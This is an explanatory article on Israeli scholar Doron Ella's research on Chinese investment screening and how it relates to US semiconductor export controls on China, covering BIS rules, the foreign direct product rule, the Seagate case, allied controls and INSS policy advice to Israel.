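# Doron Ella on US–China Technology Rivalry and Semiconductor Export Controls

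## Who Doron Ella is and how chip export controls work

Doron Ella is an Israeli scholar of Chinese foreign policy who lectures in international relations at the University of Haifa. He mainly studies China's conduct in international organisations, Chinese investment abroad, and trade between China and Israel. He did part of that work at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research institute in Tel Aviv, while the rivalry between the United States and China was spreading from trade into technology. Much of that rivalry now concerns semiconductors, the chips inside electronic devices. An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022, US export controls have required a licence to send the most powerful chips, or certain machines for making them, to China.

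### Ella's career and publications

According to his curriculum vitae, which runs to 2022, Ella studied international relations and Asian studies at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, spent a year on advanced Chinese studies at Peking University, and finished his doctorate at the Hebrew University in February 2020. His thesis, *Categorization in International Organizations* (2020), is about how China takes part in international institutions. He then held postdoctoral fellowships in Toronto and Jerusalem, and became a lecturer at Haifa in 2022. He was also a researcher in the China programme at INSS from 2016 to 2022, and in 2021 he began a regular column on China's foreign policy for the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*.

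INSS began as a centre for security studies that Tel Aviv University founded after the Yom Kippur War of 1973. According to INSS's *Vision and Mission*, the university did so because some people in and around it saw the lack of any outside body examining the premises of government policy as one possible reason Israel had been surprised. INSS now describes itself as an independent, nonpartisan institute that aims to strengthen Israel's national security. Many of its staff have held senior posts in the army, the foreign ministry or the prime minister's office, according to the Milstein Family Foundation, one of its donors. Its papers therefore often come from people close to Israeli policy, but they do not set out an institutional line. A notice in INSS publications, such as *China's Middle East Policy* by Orion, Lavi and Ella (2016), states that the opinions are the authors' alone.

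Colleagues of Ella's have written about chips. *National Technology Plan in Israel*, a January 2024 INSS memorandum by Ariel Sobelman and T.Z., examines the "Chip War" between the United States and China and its consequences for Israel. Sobelman had spent 20 years in the technology industry, almost all of them in hardware and chip companies, and T.Z. is an Israeli army officer. In the acknowledgements, Sobelman thanks the researchers of the Glazer Center, the institute's Israel-China policy centre, including Ella. He does not say when or how Ella helped, and according to the curriculum vitae, Ella's post at INSS had ended in 2022. Sobelman also takes sole responsibility for the policy recommendations and any errors. The acknowledgement is therefore not enough to attribute the memorandum's views to Ella.

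Neither of Ella's two publication lists contains a paper on chip controls. The one in his curriculum vitae stops in 2022, and the one on the University of Haifa's faculty page continues to 2024. His refereed articles cover China in the United Nations climate convention (2017), categories in international organisations (2020), the design of development banks (2021) and, with Galia Press-Barnathan, China and the World Bank. IUCC, which runs a research portal for Israeli universities, lists that last article under 2025 and also has nothing by him on chips. For INSS he wrote on Chinese investment in Israel, its regulation, and trade. Two working papers from 2022 come closest to the subject. One, with Mark Manger, tries to explain investment screening in advanced technology, in which governments review foreign purchases and investments and can block them or impose conditions on security grounds.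 The other, with Amit Sheniak, is about the international spread of China's data and cyber security policy.

Both university lists are incomplete, though. They omit two articles that Winter and Ella wrote for INSS in 2019, *The Protests in Egypt* and another on Egypt and the Chinese development model, and they do not itemise the *Haaretz* columns. Ella may well have commented on chips in a column, and the Haifa page includes relations between China and the United States among his interests. But the controls are not a subject of his listed research, so an account of how they work has to rest on other authors.

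### Chips and the machines that make them

An advanced AI chip is a processor fast enough to train or run large AI models, and therefore subject to US licensing for China. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and running the model means using those parameters to answer a request. Both consist largely of huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations, which suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many of them at once. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) counts GPUs as advanced semiconductors, along with other logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which store data. High-bandwidth memory is particularly important because a fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. Manufacturers join the processor and this memory in a single unit, a step called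 advanced packaging.

Most companies that design these chips do not manufacture them. Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), the two American designers whose products appear most often in the US rules, have their AI chips made in Taiwan, mainly by the contract manufacturer TSMC. In China, Huawei designs a competing line called Ascend. Chinese industrial policymakers have long treated reliance on foreign supply as a weakness. Sobelman and T.Z. observe that "Made in China 2025", the government's plan for leadership in advanced manufacturing, depended on technology that China lacked, especially advanced chips, and so increased China's need for imports from Taiwan and the West.

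Chipmaking tools are the machines that build up a chip in layers on a disc of silicon. Deposition machines lay down a thin film of material, lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern on it, and etching machines cut away what the pattern does not protect. The factory repeats this cycle many times. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns, which is why the US rules single out lithography with deep ultraviolet and, above all, extreme ultraviolet light. Finer patterns allow smaller circuits, which calculate faster and use less power for the same work.

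The United States, the Netherlands and Japan are the most important of the few countries that make chipmaking tools. According to the Congressional Research Service, direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, before the controls, and fell to $4.2 billion in 2024. *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, describes Japan and the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, as producers of key components for the Chinese market. If only the United States banned tool sales, China could still buy from these two countries, and Washington has negotiated with both governments to bring their controls into line with its own.

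### How a licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how the controls work. Every entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a number and a stated reason for control. Chips above a certain performance are listed under 3A090, for example, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The item and its destination together determine whether an exporter needs a licence.

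An exporter may also need a license because of who the buyer is, even for goods it could otherwise ship freely. BIS maintains the Entity List, which names foreign firms and people, including Huawei, whose activities it considers contrary, or potentially contrary, to US national security or foreign policy. A rule about items applies to every buyer in a country, but it depends on a technical threshold, so a designer can build a chip that falls just below it. Listing buyers avoids that problem but covers only those on the list.

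How tightly the controls restrict exports depends on the standard BIS applies to licence applications as well as on the list. Under a "presumption of denial", the bureau starts from refusal, which some lawyers regard as an effective ban. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts. Until January 2026, BIS presumed denial for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. It then moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States test them against technical limits. Nvidia still needed a licence after the change, but its chances of getting one had improved considerably.

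### Goods made outside the United States

Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States. US law covers foreign goods that contain more than a minimal share of American content, but a chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain very little. The foreign direct product rule addresses this gap by requiring a licence for certain goods made abroad with controlled US technology.

There are in fact several such rules, and BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* show a common structure. An item has to meet two conditions. The first concerns its production, and there are two ways of meeting it:

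- the item is the direct product of specified technology or software that US export law controls; or
- it comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that has a "major component" of which this is true.

A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single machine derived from American technology can be enough. The second condition concerns the destination or the customer. In the November 2024 version of the rule for advanced computing, an item meets this condition if there is "knowledge" that it is going to one of a group of countries that includes China, or to a company anywhere that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

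Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes a 3A090-class chip on a line where one essential machine is the direct product of listed US technology, and a local distributor knowingly sells the chip to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The chip is subject to US export regulations even though it never enters the United States or China and no American firm need take part in the sale. The licence requirement depends separately on the item, destination, use and user, but for this class of chip and this kind of customer, the distributor normally needs one.

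BIS enforced the rule against the hard-drive maker Seagate, in a case that Ofer Granot and Daniel Rosenblatt describe in INSS's *Tightened Global Enforcement of US Export Controls* (June 2023). In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to goods for Huawei. Two other hard-drive suppliers suspended their sales to Huawei until they had licences, but Seagate kept selling. Between August 2020 and September 2021 it sold Huawei 7.4 million drives, made outside the United States, for about $1.1 billion. In April 2023 BIS imposed a civil fine of $300 million on two Seagate companies, one Singaporean and one American. The fine was more than twice the net profit on the sales, and at that time the largest civil fine in the bureau's history. Granot and Rosenblatt point out that an Israeli company can break the American rules without breaking any Israeli law, because Israel's own restrictions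 on exports to China are much looser. In December 2024 BIS added further foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, which brought some foreign-made tools under the same kind of control as foreign-made chips.

### From fewer chips to a smaller gain

The US government does not object to chips as such. It objects to some of the things China could do with them, and the policy rests on a chain of cause and effect that leads from the one to the other:

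1. If BIS refuses licences, Chinese buyers get fewer and slower advanced AI chips from abroad, and Chinese factories get fewer of the tools they need to make their own.
2. If Chinese organisations have fewer and slower chips, they have less compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running AI models.
3. If they have less compute, they train AI models more slowly and cannot run them on the same scale.
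4. If their AI is slower to arrive and scarcer in use, China's armed forces and economy gain less from it.

The first step has to include both chips and the tools for making them. If the United States withheld only chips, China could buy the tools and make substitutes, and withholding only tools would let China keep buying chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that introduced the controls that October, therefore treats a Chinese ability to produce advanced chips at home as contrary to US interests in itself. Supporters disagree somewhat about where the United States has leverage. Christopher McGuire, a former official who had worked on these policies, told a House subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) that controls on tools and on advanced chips are among the most powerful instruments Washington has. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) names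 memory, packaging and logic chips as the three components that will decide whether China catches up, and thinks the United States has limited direct leverage over memory and packaging.

The step from chips to compute is close to arithmetic. As a rough approximation,

*C = N × R × U × T*

where *C* is the total calculation, *N* the number of chips, *R* the peak speed of each, *U* the fraction of that speed which the chips reach in practice, and *T* the time for which they run. A training run that takes 10,000 chips three months would take 5,000 of the same chips about six. The developer could also keep to three months and train with half the calculation. Slower chips have the same effect as fewer chips, and poor memory or slow connections between chips lower *U*.

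But a control on shipments to China does not cover a Chinese firm that rents time on chips in someone else's data centre in a third country. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this gap, which BIS (2026) says brings the treatment of remote access closer to the controls on physical shipment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule requires a licence for advanced computing items in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China.

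A compute shortage affects training models and running them differently. A developer without enough compute for training releases a given model later or releases a weaker one. A developer without enough to run models may have an excellent one but be unable to serve many customers or keep many copies working on a task. The argument from compute to AI also assumes that developers cannot compensate with better methods, which would produce the same model with a smaller *C*.

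To support the last step, BIS's 2022 preamble describes China as using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and to monitor its citizens. It also mentions the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes a great deal of calculation with or without AI, so that part of the case links compute directly to military gain. BIS consistently described its target as uses contrary to US interests, but it applied the controls to all of China, citing "military-civil fusion". This is the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian and defence industry, which makes it hard for a seller to tell what a customer will do with a product.

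Other accounts emphasize the economic part of the argument more. The Congressional Research Service describes US policy since 2018 as an effort to keep the American lead in chips, computing and AI and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities in defence, intelligence and other areas. Craig Singleton, quoted by FDD Action, makes the broadest version of the claim, that "in the AI race, compute is power."

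## Before the controls: Ella on Chinese investment and technology, 2018 to 2022

In the years before the chip controls, Ella wrote about how China could obtain foreign technology by buying the companies that develop it, or shares in them. Several of these texts mention chips as one sensitive industry among others, such as ports, electricity and cyber security.

### First warnings, 2018

*Decisions from China's National People's Congress* (Ella, 2018) examines what the March 2018 congress meant for Israel. Much of the essay covers the defence budget, the reorganisation of the ministries and President Xi Jinping's power after the delegates abolished his term limit. On technology, Ella thought that "Made in China 2025" could make China a competitor in the knowledge-intensive industries where Israel had an advantage. As evidence he cited an international innovation index, in which China climbed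 from 25th to 22nd between 2016 and 2017. But Israel climbed from 21st to 17th in the same period, so China was not catching up on this measure.

Ella wrote that China's progress in making chips was one of Washington's main fears and had led the Trump administration to block several Chinese investments in American chip companies. Chinese investors then turned to other countries, including Israel, where he saw growing interest in chip technology for smartphones, very large computers and cloud services. He cited no source for that interest and named no Israeli chip company. He advised Israel to create a "balanced" mechanism to review foreign purchases of high-tech companies, and to make sure business with China in fields the United States considered strategic did not damage relations with Washington.

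That November, Lavi and Ella (2018) reported in *Israel-China Ties* that Chinese investment in Israeli high-tech companies had grown from $232 million in 2013 to $596 million in 2017, according to the Israeli research firm IVC. They wanted the government to decide in advance which industries were not for sale. They also wanted it to consider all of an investor's holdings together, because Chinese companies often expand outside their original business and could build a dominant position through purchases that each looked harmless.

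### How investment screening works

Ella developed the proposal most fully in a chapter published the following year. In *Regulation of Foreign Investments and Acquisitions*, Ella (2019) compares investment screening in the United States, Australia, Canada and Germany with Israel's rules, drawing on official documents, press reports and conversations with Israeli officials.

Screening usually begins when a deal meets some trigger, such as the size of the stake or the industry. Officials from economic and security ministries then assess it, in some countries with help from the intelligence services. A minister, the cabinet or the president makes the decision. The four systems differed as follows when Ella wrote:

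| Country | Who decides | Main triggers or grounds for review | Government-owned buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, advised by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | A threat to national security, or foreign control of strategic assets | A longer and more critical investigation if a foreign government could gain control of essential assets |
| Australia | The finance minister, advised by a review board | At least 20 percent of a company worth over $252 million; farmland over $15 million | Lower thresholds, and a check for political or strategic motives |
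| Canada | The industry minister, or the cabinet in security cases | A company worth over $600 million; any deal that could threaten security | A lower threshold of $354 million |
| Germany | The economy ministry, with the government's approval | Over 25 percent of a company, for a buyer outside the EU, if the deal threatens security or public order | No separate rule in Ella's account |

The laws give governments broad grounds for refusing deals. Australia keeps its definition of "national interest" deliberately vague, and Canada does not define national security or set a minimum deal size for security reviews. This lets governments act on deals that nobody foresaw, but investors cannot be sure whether a deal will be approved. In 2016 Australia blocked the sale of a cattle company, partly because some of its land lay in a missile-testing area, and then blocked the sale of an electricity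 network. In both cases the parties had already signed contracts, and the Chinese side complained of discrimination.

Ella's sample of Chinese purchases that foreign regulators stopped in 2016 and 2017 contains seven deals, four of them for chip companies. The Obama administration blocked a Chinese fund's purchase of Aixtron, a German company in the chip industry with branches in the United States, on the grounds that its products had military uses. The state-owned company Tsinghua Unigroup was the buyer in four of the seven deals, three in Taiwan and one in the United States. Ella lists its $3.8 billion deal with the American data-storage company Western Digital as blocked, although Tsinghua withdrew because it expected CFIUS to refuse. The chip company Fairchild also expected a refusal, and rejected a Chinese offer of $2.6 billion even though American bidders had offered less. Screening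 can evidently stop a purchase without a formal refusal, so a count of refusals understates its effect.

### The risk in Chinese purchases

Ella gives four reasons for watching Chinese buyers in particular. One is the Communist Party's hold on business. The state wholly or partly owns many of the Chinese companies that can afford to buy abroad, and according to official figures, over 70 percent of private companies had party cells in 2017. A buyer may therefore be pursuing the government's aims as well as profit, and may have loans from state banks that its competitors cannot match. Another is China's policy of buying foreign technology and adapting it at home, which makes China a competitor of the Israeli companies it invests in.

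China also uses economic ties to get its way politically. Ella's example is Greece, which vetoed an EU statement on human rights in China after a Chinese state company took control of the port of Piraeus. The order of events fits his argument but does not prove that the investment caused the veto. His last reason is that China's rival, the United States, is Israel's indispensable ally.

Technology companies also raise a military concern. Ella reports American claims that China was adapting AI and robotics for unmanned vehicles and aircraft, and using facial recognition to track its citizens. He also reports a 2017 warning from senior figures in the American technology industry that China would overtake the United States in advanced AI within five years. He writes that China was trying to catch up in semiconductors through foreign acquisitions, industrial espionage, $150 billion in subsidies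 and the hiring of engineers, mainly from Taiwan.

Ella's Israeli evidence on chips is mixed. He names Alma Lasers as a semiconductor specialist that a Chinese company bought, but his appendix lists it under medical technology, with semiconductors only in brackets. Toga Networks, which designed communications chips, is a better example. Huawei secretly bought it in 2010 and made it a development centre with more than 200 employees. Other Israeli companies complained that Toga was hiring away their senior engineers and that the resulting intellectual property ended up in China.

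No Israeli body was responsible for reviewing such a purchase. Each regulator oversaw its own field. The insurance commissioner, for example, stopped Chinese purchases of two insurers because of the buyers' finances and corporate structure. The state did license exports of military and dual-use products. In 2016 an interministerial committee under the defence ministry's export control agency also proposed special supervision for sales of cyber companies, but the industry objected and Prime Minister Netanyahu dropped the plan. The owners of a company that needed a licence to export a sensitive product could therefore sell the whole company without a comparable review.

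Ella did not think Israel necessarily needed a central body like CFIUS. An interministerial committee could give the responsible regulator non-binding advice, or the government could write security conditions into its tenders. In either case, he wanted published criteria, such as the size of the deal, the type of investor and the investor's other holdings in Israel, applied equally to every country to avoid provoking Beijing. He also advised particular care over Chinese purchases in cyber technology and semiconductors because of American interests. That is hard to combine with equal treatment, since rules that apply to everyone can still mostly affect one country. *Israel's Approach To Limitation Of Foreign Investments* (Iakimova, 2024) finds that the committee Israel eventually created has dealt mainly with Chinese deals, while Japanese and Indian investors face practically no restrictions.

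### A committee without high technology

The Israeli cabinet decided to create that committee on 30 October 2019, under American pressure. Ella (2019), in *A Regulatory Mechanism to Oversee Foreign Investment in Israel*, called the decision necessary but noted that the committee's design was weak compared with those abroad. The committee was not backed by an investment law. It advised regulators instead of political leaders, and the regulators could choose whether to consult it. The government also had not announced any stricter treatment of state-owned buyers.

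The committee also could not examine deals that needed no government approval, which excluded most of high technology. Israel's economic ministries and technology companies preferred this because the industry depends on foreign capital. Ella understood their reasoning but noted that AI, cyber security, big data and robotics had both civilian and military uses. He described the United States as trying to keep its lead partly by preventing the transfer of advanced technologies to China, which is also the purpose of the later chip controls. He recommended that Israel define the covered sectors clearly, in coordination with Washington, and look for ways to manage the risk in high technology. He also asked for continuous support from the intelligence agencies and protection from political interference.

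Ella returned to intelligence in a Hebrew article, *מודיעין והשקעות זרות* ("Intelligence and Foreign Direct Investments", 2020). According to its abstract, the new mechanism immediately needed a knowledge system to supply it with relevant intelligence in real time.

### How much China bought

In *Chinese Investments in Israel*, Ella (2021) tested the claim that China was becoming a major player in the Israeli economy. He used press reports, IVC and the business database Crunchbase to build a database of 463 investments, mergers and acquisitions between 2002 and 2020. Of these deals, 449 were in technology, including 39 in chips and semiconductors.

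State-owned companies supplied 53 percent of the reported money but made only 5 percent of the deals, because they mostly paid for large infrastructure projects. Venture capital funds made 305 deals, usually as one of several investors in a young company. A screening rule that applies only when an investor gains control of a company would miss many of these small stakes. Ella mentions the concern that such funds can carry Chinese money and influence into sensitive industries that might otherwise be closed to them.

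The number of technology deals reached 72 in 2018, fell to 38 in 2019 and recovered slightly to 45 in 2020. Ella suggests several causes: Beijing's limits on moving capital abroad, the pandemic, American pressure and perhaps Israel's decision to set up a screening committee. His data are not enough to separate their effects, and he warns that two years are too few to establish a trend. INSS's *Trends in Chinese Investment in Israel* (2026) describes a more cautious and selective Chinese investment strategy worldwide since the pandemic, which makes it more likely that the fall after 2018 was more than a brief dip.

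The dollar amounts are much less reliable than the number of deals. Only 131 of the 449 technology deals and eight of the 39 chip deals had a published value, and those eight totaled about $300 million. Ella writes that reported amounts declined steadily after 2016, but that year's total includes $4.4 billion for Playtika, a mobile game maker unrelated to sensitive technology. Without that purchase, the reported total did not decline steadily. It was about $400 million in 2016, fell to $214 million in 2017, rose to $431 million in 2018 and $586 million in 2019, then fell to $146 million in 2020.

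Ella concluded that China remained a minor investor in Israel, with less than 10 percent of the country's foreign capital. The United States was concerned about the kind of company that Chinese investors chose. They were still making four to seven chip deals a year, and Israel's screening committee had no authority over those deals. Ella therefore recommended that Israel consider extending the committee's remit to semiconductors and parts of the life sciences and software industries, partly to build trust with Washington.

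### Why governments screen

Ella's work with Mark Manger moved from what Israel should do to why governments screen investment. "Innovation and the Chinese Threat: Explaining Investment Screening at the Forefront of Technology" was presented at two conferences in 2022 and selected for a Princeton workshop that October, according to Ella's curriculum vitae. The title only links innovation with a perceived threat from China, and the curriculum vitae gives no hypothesis, data or finding. The more recent University of Haifa list does not include the paper.

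Bauerle Danzman and Meunier, who have published on the same question, built a dataset of screening rules in OECD countries. In *Naive No More* (2023), they explain differences among European systems by public debt, Chinese investment, research and development spending, and geography. The Centre for European Reform (2026), a think tank, draws a more direct link to chips, reporting that many EU members strengthened their screening after a wave of takeovers of semiconductor companies, including Nexperia.

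The United States widened its own investment screening in 2018. *Investment Screening, Industrial Policy, and Strategic Assets*, by Wilse-Samson, reports that the new law extended CFIUS's reach to young companies and to stakes too small to give control, and required investors to declare certain technology deals. Wilse-Samson attributes a 95 percent fall in Chinese investment in American technology between 2016 and 2024 to policy rather than market forces. That probably gives the law too much credit. Ella reproduces figures showing that total Chinese investment in the United States had already dropped from $46.5 billion in 2016 to $5.4 billion in 2018, the year Congress passed the law. Beijing was also restricting capital outflows in that period.

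### Buying the company and buying the product

Investment screening stops a rival from acquiring a technology company, along with its engineers, patents and unfinished designs, while export controls stop the rival from buying the company's products. Even strict screening would therefore not have affected Israel's exports of electronic components to China. According to Ella, these components made up about half of Israel's exports to China between 2015 and 2018, and Intel supplied over 80 percent of them, chiefly chips from its Israeli factories that went to China for testing and assembly.

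Export controls alone do not stop a Chinese investor from buying a company. They overlap with investment screening because they can cover know-how as well as goods, so a new Chinese owner might need a licence to send the company's designs to China. But the owner would still decide what the company developed next and whom it hired.

Blocking a purchase and controlling exports also impose different costs. When a government blocks a purchase, the owners lose one bidder and the company can go on selling to China. An export control takes away sales for as long as it lasts, and officials have to enforce it shipment by shipment. But it can reach further. A government can normally screen only deals with a connection to its own territory, such as Aixtron's American branches, whereas the foreign direct product rule covers chips from a factory in Taiwan.

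Ella does not discuss a ban on selling chips to China in these texts, so applying his arguments to one is an inference, not his stated view. His point about the blurred line between private and state companies carries over well, since it is close to BIS's reason for applying the controls to all of China. His argument about dual-use technology applies at least as strongly to chips, since the same processor can train a commercial model or a military one. Just as Chinese investors shifted from America to Israel, China could turn to Dutch and Japanese toolmakers if only the United States refused to sell.

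Ella's argument about political leverage does not apply to chip export controls. Chinese ownership of an Israeli port may give Beijing influence over Israel, but a Chinese company's dependence on American chips gives Washington influence over China, and an export ban uses up some of it. His argument about learning applies only in part. Chinese owners of a chip designer can learn how to design chips, and buyers of chipmaking tools gain the means to manufacture them. But the buyer of a finished AI chip mainly gets computing power, and refusing the sale may send that customer to a Chinese manufacturer, who learns from the extra business. Ella's advice to apply the same criteria to every country fits the controls least, because their purpose is to treat China differently.

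## The first chip controls and China's response, October 2022 to 2024

No known article or interview by Ella from October 2022 to December 2024 is about chips, AI or decoupling. Other INSS authors wrote about the new American controls in those years, mainly to advise Israel on how to respond.

### The October 2022 rules

BIS issued the first set of rules on 7 October 2022. According to the legal summary *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, they restricted China's access to the most advanced American chips, the software for designing them, and chipmaking tools and their components. Americans, such as engineers, also needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China, even if no goods crossed a border. BIS also used the foreign direct product rule to apply the controls to manufacturers in other countries. Nearly every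 high-end chip in the world depended on some American technology, and China had no substitutes of equal quality.

A chip needed a licence if it reached two thresholds. One was a score for calculating speed:

*score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation*

A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In their INSS memorandum of January 2024, Sobelman and T.Z. give the speed threshold as 300 terabytes per second, but bytes measure data, not calculation. The correct figure is 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,800.

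The BIS rules covered tools and services for plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, working memory at 18 nanometres and below, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. The nanometre figure names a manufacturing generation, and a smaller number means a more advanced one. Sobelman and T.Z. point out that suppliers also had to stop servicing machines that such plants already owned.

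The memorandum treats all this as part of the CHIPS and Science Act, which it dates in places to October 2022. President Biden signed that act on 9 August 2022, and BIS issued the export rules separately, under its existing powers. The act attaches conditions to the money it pays companies to build factories in the United States. A foreign company can avoid those conditions by not applying for the money, but it cannot opt out of the export controls.

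### How BIS closed the gaps

Nvidia soon offered the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. That was below the second threshold, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. For a year, Chinese developers could legally buy chips that were only somewhat worse than the A100 for training large models.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange threshold, which brought the A800 under control. It also added a test of "performance density", the speed score divided by the chip's area, because a buyer might otherwise combine many small chips that each fell below the limit. Chinese companies could buy chips through foreign subsidiaries or dealers in third countries, so BIS extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and to dozens of other countries. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Expands Export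 Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a law firm's summary, adds that BIS put 13 entities involved in developing such chips in China on the Entity List.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under 2,400, one of the new limits. It calculated much more slowly than the A100 but had very fast memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them. The 2023 rules thus restricted training models more tightly than running them.

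The December 2024 revision covered memory and chipmaking tools. Until then, a Chinese company that designed its own AI processor could buy high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and combine the two in one unit. BIS now required a licence for that memory. It also extended its control over chipmaking tools made abroad with American technology, as The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) explains. Previously, a toolmaker could supply a Chinese factory from a plant in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore.

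In *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds the same three aims behind all three sets of rules: keeping advanced AI chips from China, preventing China from obtaining or making alternatives, and limiting the damage to American companies by letting them sell less advanced products. The last aim conflicts with the other two, because customers already have a chip just below the threshold by the time BIS learns how useful it is.

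### Japan and the Netherlands

Washington needed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking tools as well, but their governments lacked the same legal powers. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) finds that American allies often lack an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or the Entity List, although most can control some chips and tools.

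In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement with Washington. Sobelman and T.Z. (2023) wrote in *The "Chips Alliance"* that the two countries had agreed to enforce the American restrictions, which would deny China essential equipment and hamper its independent chipmaking. The terms were confidential, but Sobelman and T.Z. expected both to receive compensation for lost sales and better access to future American technology.

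Their memorandum a year later is more careful. By then they expected Dutch and Japanese restrictions to be narrower than the American ones, for example by not limiting citizens' work for Chinese companies. They still thought even minimal restrictions would seriously impede Chinese manufacturers, because the two countries lead the world in lithography machines.

Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had already kept extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from China, began to require them for its more advanced deep ultraviolet machines that September. Chinese factories therefore had nine to eleven months after the American rules to order from Japanese and Dutch suppliers. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from Japan and the European Union rose after the United States restricted its own, so some of the sales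 American companies lost went to their competitors.

Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions from Washington's December 2024 controls on foreign-made tools, according to The Asia Group, which expected both countries to announce related controls of their own in exchange. Israel, which makes machines for inspecting and measuring chips, received no exemption.

### What the INSS authors advised Israel

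Sobelman and T.Z. had urged Israel in February 2023 to avoid ambiguity about China. They wanted the government to write a policy on trade with China to build confidence with the United States and its partners. They also recommended a review of Israel's supply chains, more local manufacturing, and talks on chips with Washington and the European Union, in which Israel could offer its strength in research.

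The memorandum treats this as a choice between industrial policies. Israel could leave its high-tech industry to develop as before, encourage private investors to move into hardware, or set up a public investment fund and pay for part of the change itself. The memorandum includes a fourth option, complete self-reliance, only to show how unrealistic it would be. Most of the Israeli industry leaders interviewed preferred encouragement without new public money and considered it the most realistic choice. Sobelman prefers the public fund. He argues that Israel has had no private initiatives in the field because factories cost too much at the start for private investors. He concedes that Israel could not match what larger economies were spending (€43 billion in the European Union's case) and would probably need American and European support. He thinks an Israeli plan that followed American strategy,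 including restrictions on trade with China, would make that support more likely, but he does not estimate how much Chinese trade Israel would lose.

Granot and Rosenblatt's June 2023 article for INSS makes a more limited recommendation. They write that Israel is entitled to set its own export restrictions and need not copy the American ones. They are concerned that Israeli companies may break American rules without realising it, and they use the Seagate case to show how expensive that can be.

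Seagate's fine for its unlicensed sales to Huawei came to about $41 for each hard drive, which had sold for about $149. The fine exceeded Seagate's profit on the sales, so the company would have done better to stop selling to Huawei, as its competitors did. Instead it became Huawei's only supplier of drives, signed a strategic cooperation agreement with it and gave it the credit it needed to complete the purchases. The settlement also subjected Seagate to annual inspections, and if it commits another violation within five years, it could lose the right to export goods subject to American export controls.

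Granot and Rosenblatt note that hard drives were not among the technologies that most worried Washington, and that the sales took place before the rules of October 2022. They presume that violating the newer rules would bring a harsher penalty. They also warn Israeli companies against treating a competitor's withdrawal from China as an opportunity, because American officials took a particularly severe view of Seagate's gain in market share.

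The Seagate case is not a perfect guide for Israel. Seagate is a large group that includes an American company, so BIS could easily fine it and credibly threaten its future business. A small Israeli supplier with no American operations would be harder to fine. But BIS can put such a company on the Entity List, as it did with the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru, and many Israeli technology companies depend on American investors, suppliers or customers.

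Israel's economy ministry already required exporters applying for a licence to declare in writing that no foreign country restricted the re-export of their goods. Granot and Rosenblatt recommended that officials also quietly pass on American concerns early, so that companies could stop doubtful sales before BIS began enforcement. They thought this might eventually help Israel get easier access to controlled American goods, as Japan and Australia had.

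Sobelman, Granot and Rosenblatt all wanted to reassure Washington. Sobelman proposed Israeli restrictions on trade with China, while Granot and Rosenblatt wanted to preserve as much of that trade as American rules allowed. Their approach sacrifices less trade, but it may also gain Israel less from Washington, since Japan and the Netherlands received their exemptions in return for national controls. The war that began in October 2023 probably strengthened Sobelman's case. In another INSS article, *American Strategy and Policy toward China*, Guiski (2025) describes China's policy towards Israel since then as harsh, and advises Israel to remain a valuable partner to a United States whose first priority is China.

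### How China responded

Sobelman and T.Z. expected the controls to delay Chinese chipmakers by "several years at least", even if the companies overcame the technical difficulties. They thought SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, might have to retreat from 14-nanometre chips to older generations. They add that Huawei intended to make chips with older equipment, but that the US administration believed this equipment would need American maintenance, which would no longer be available.

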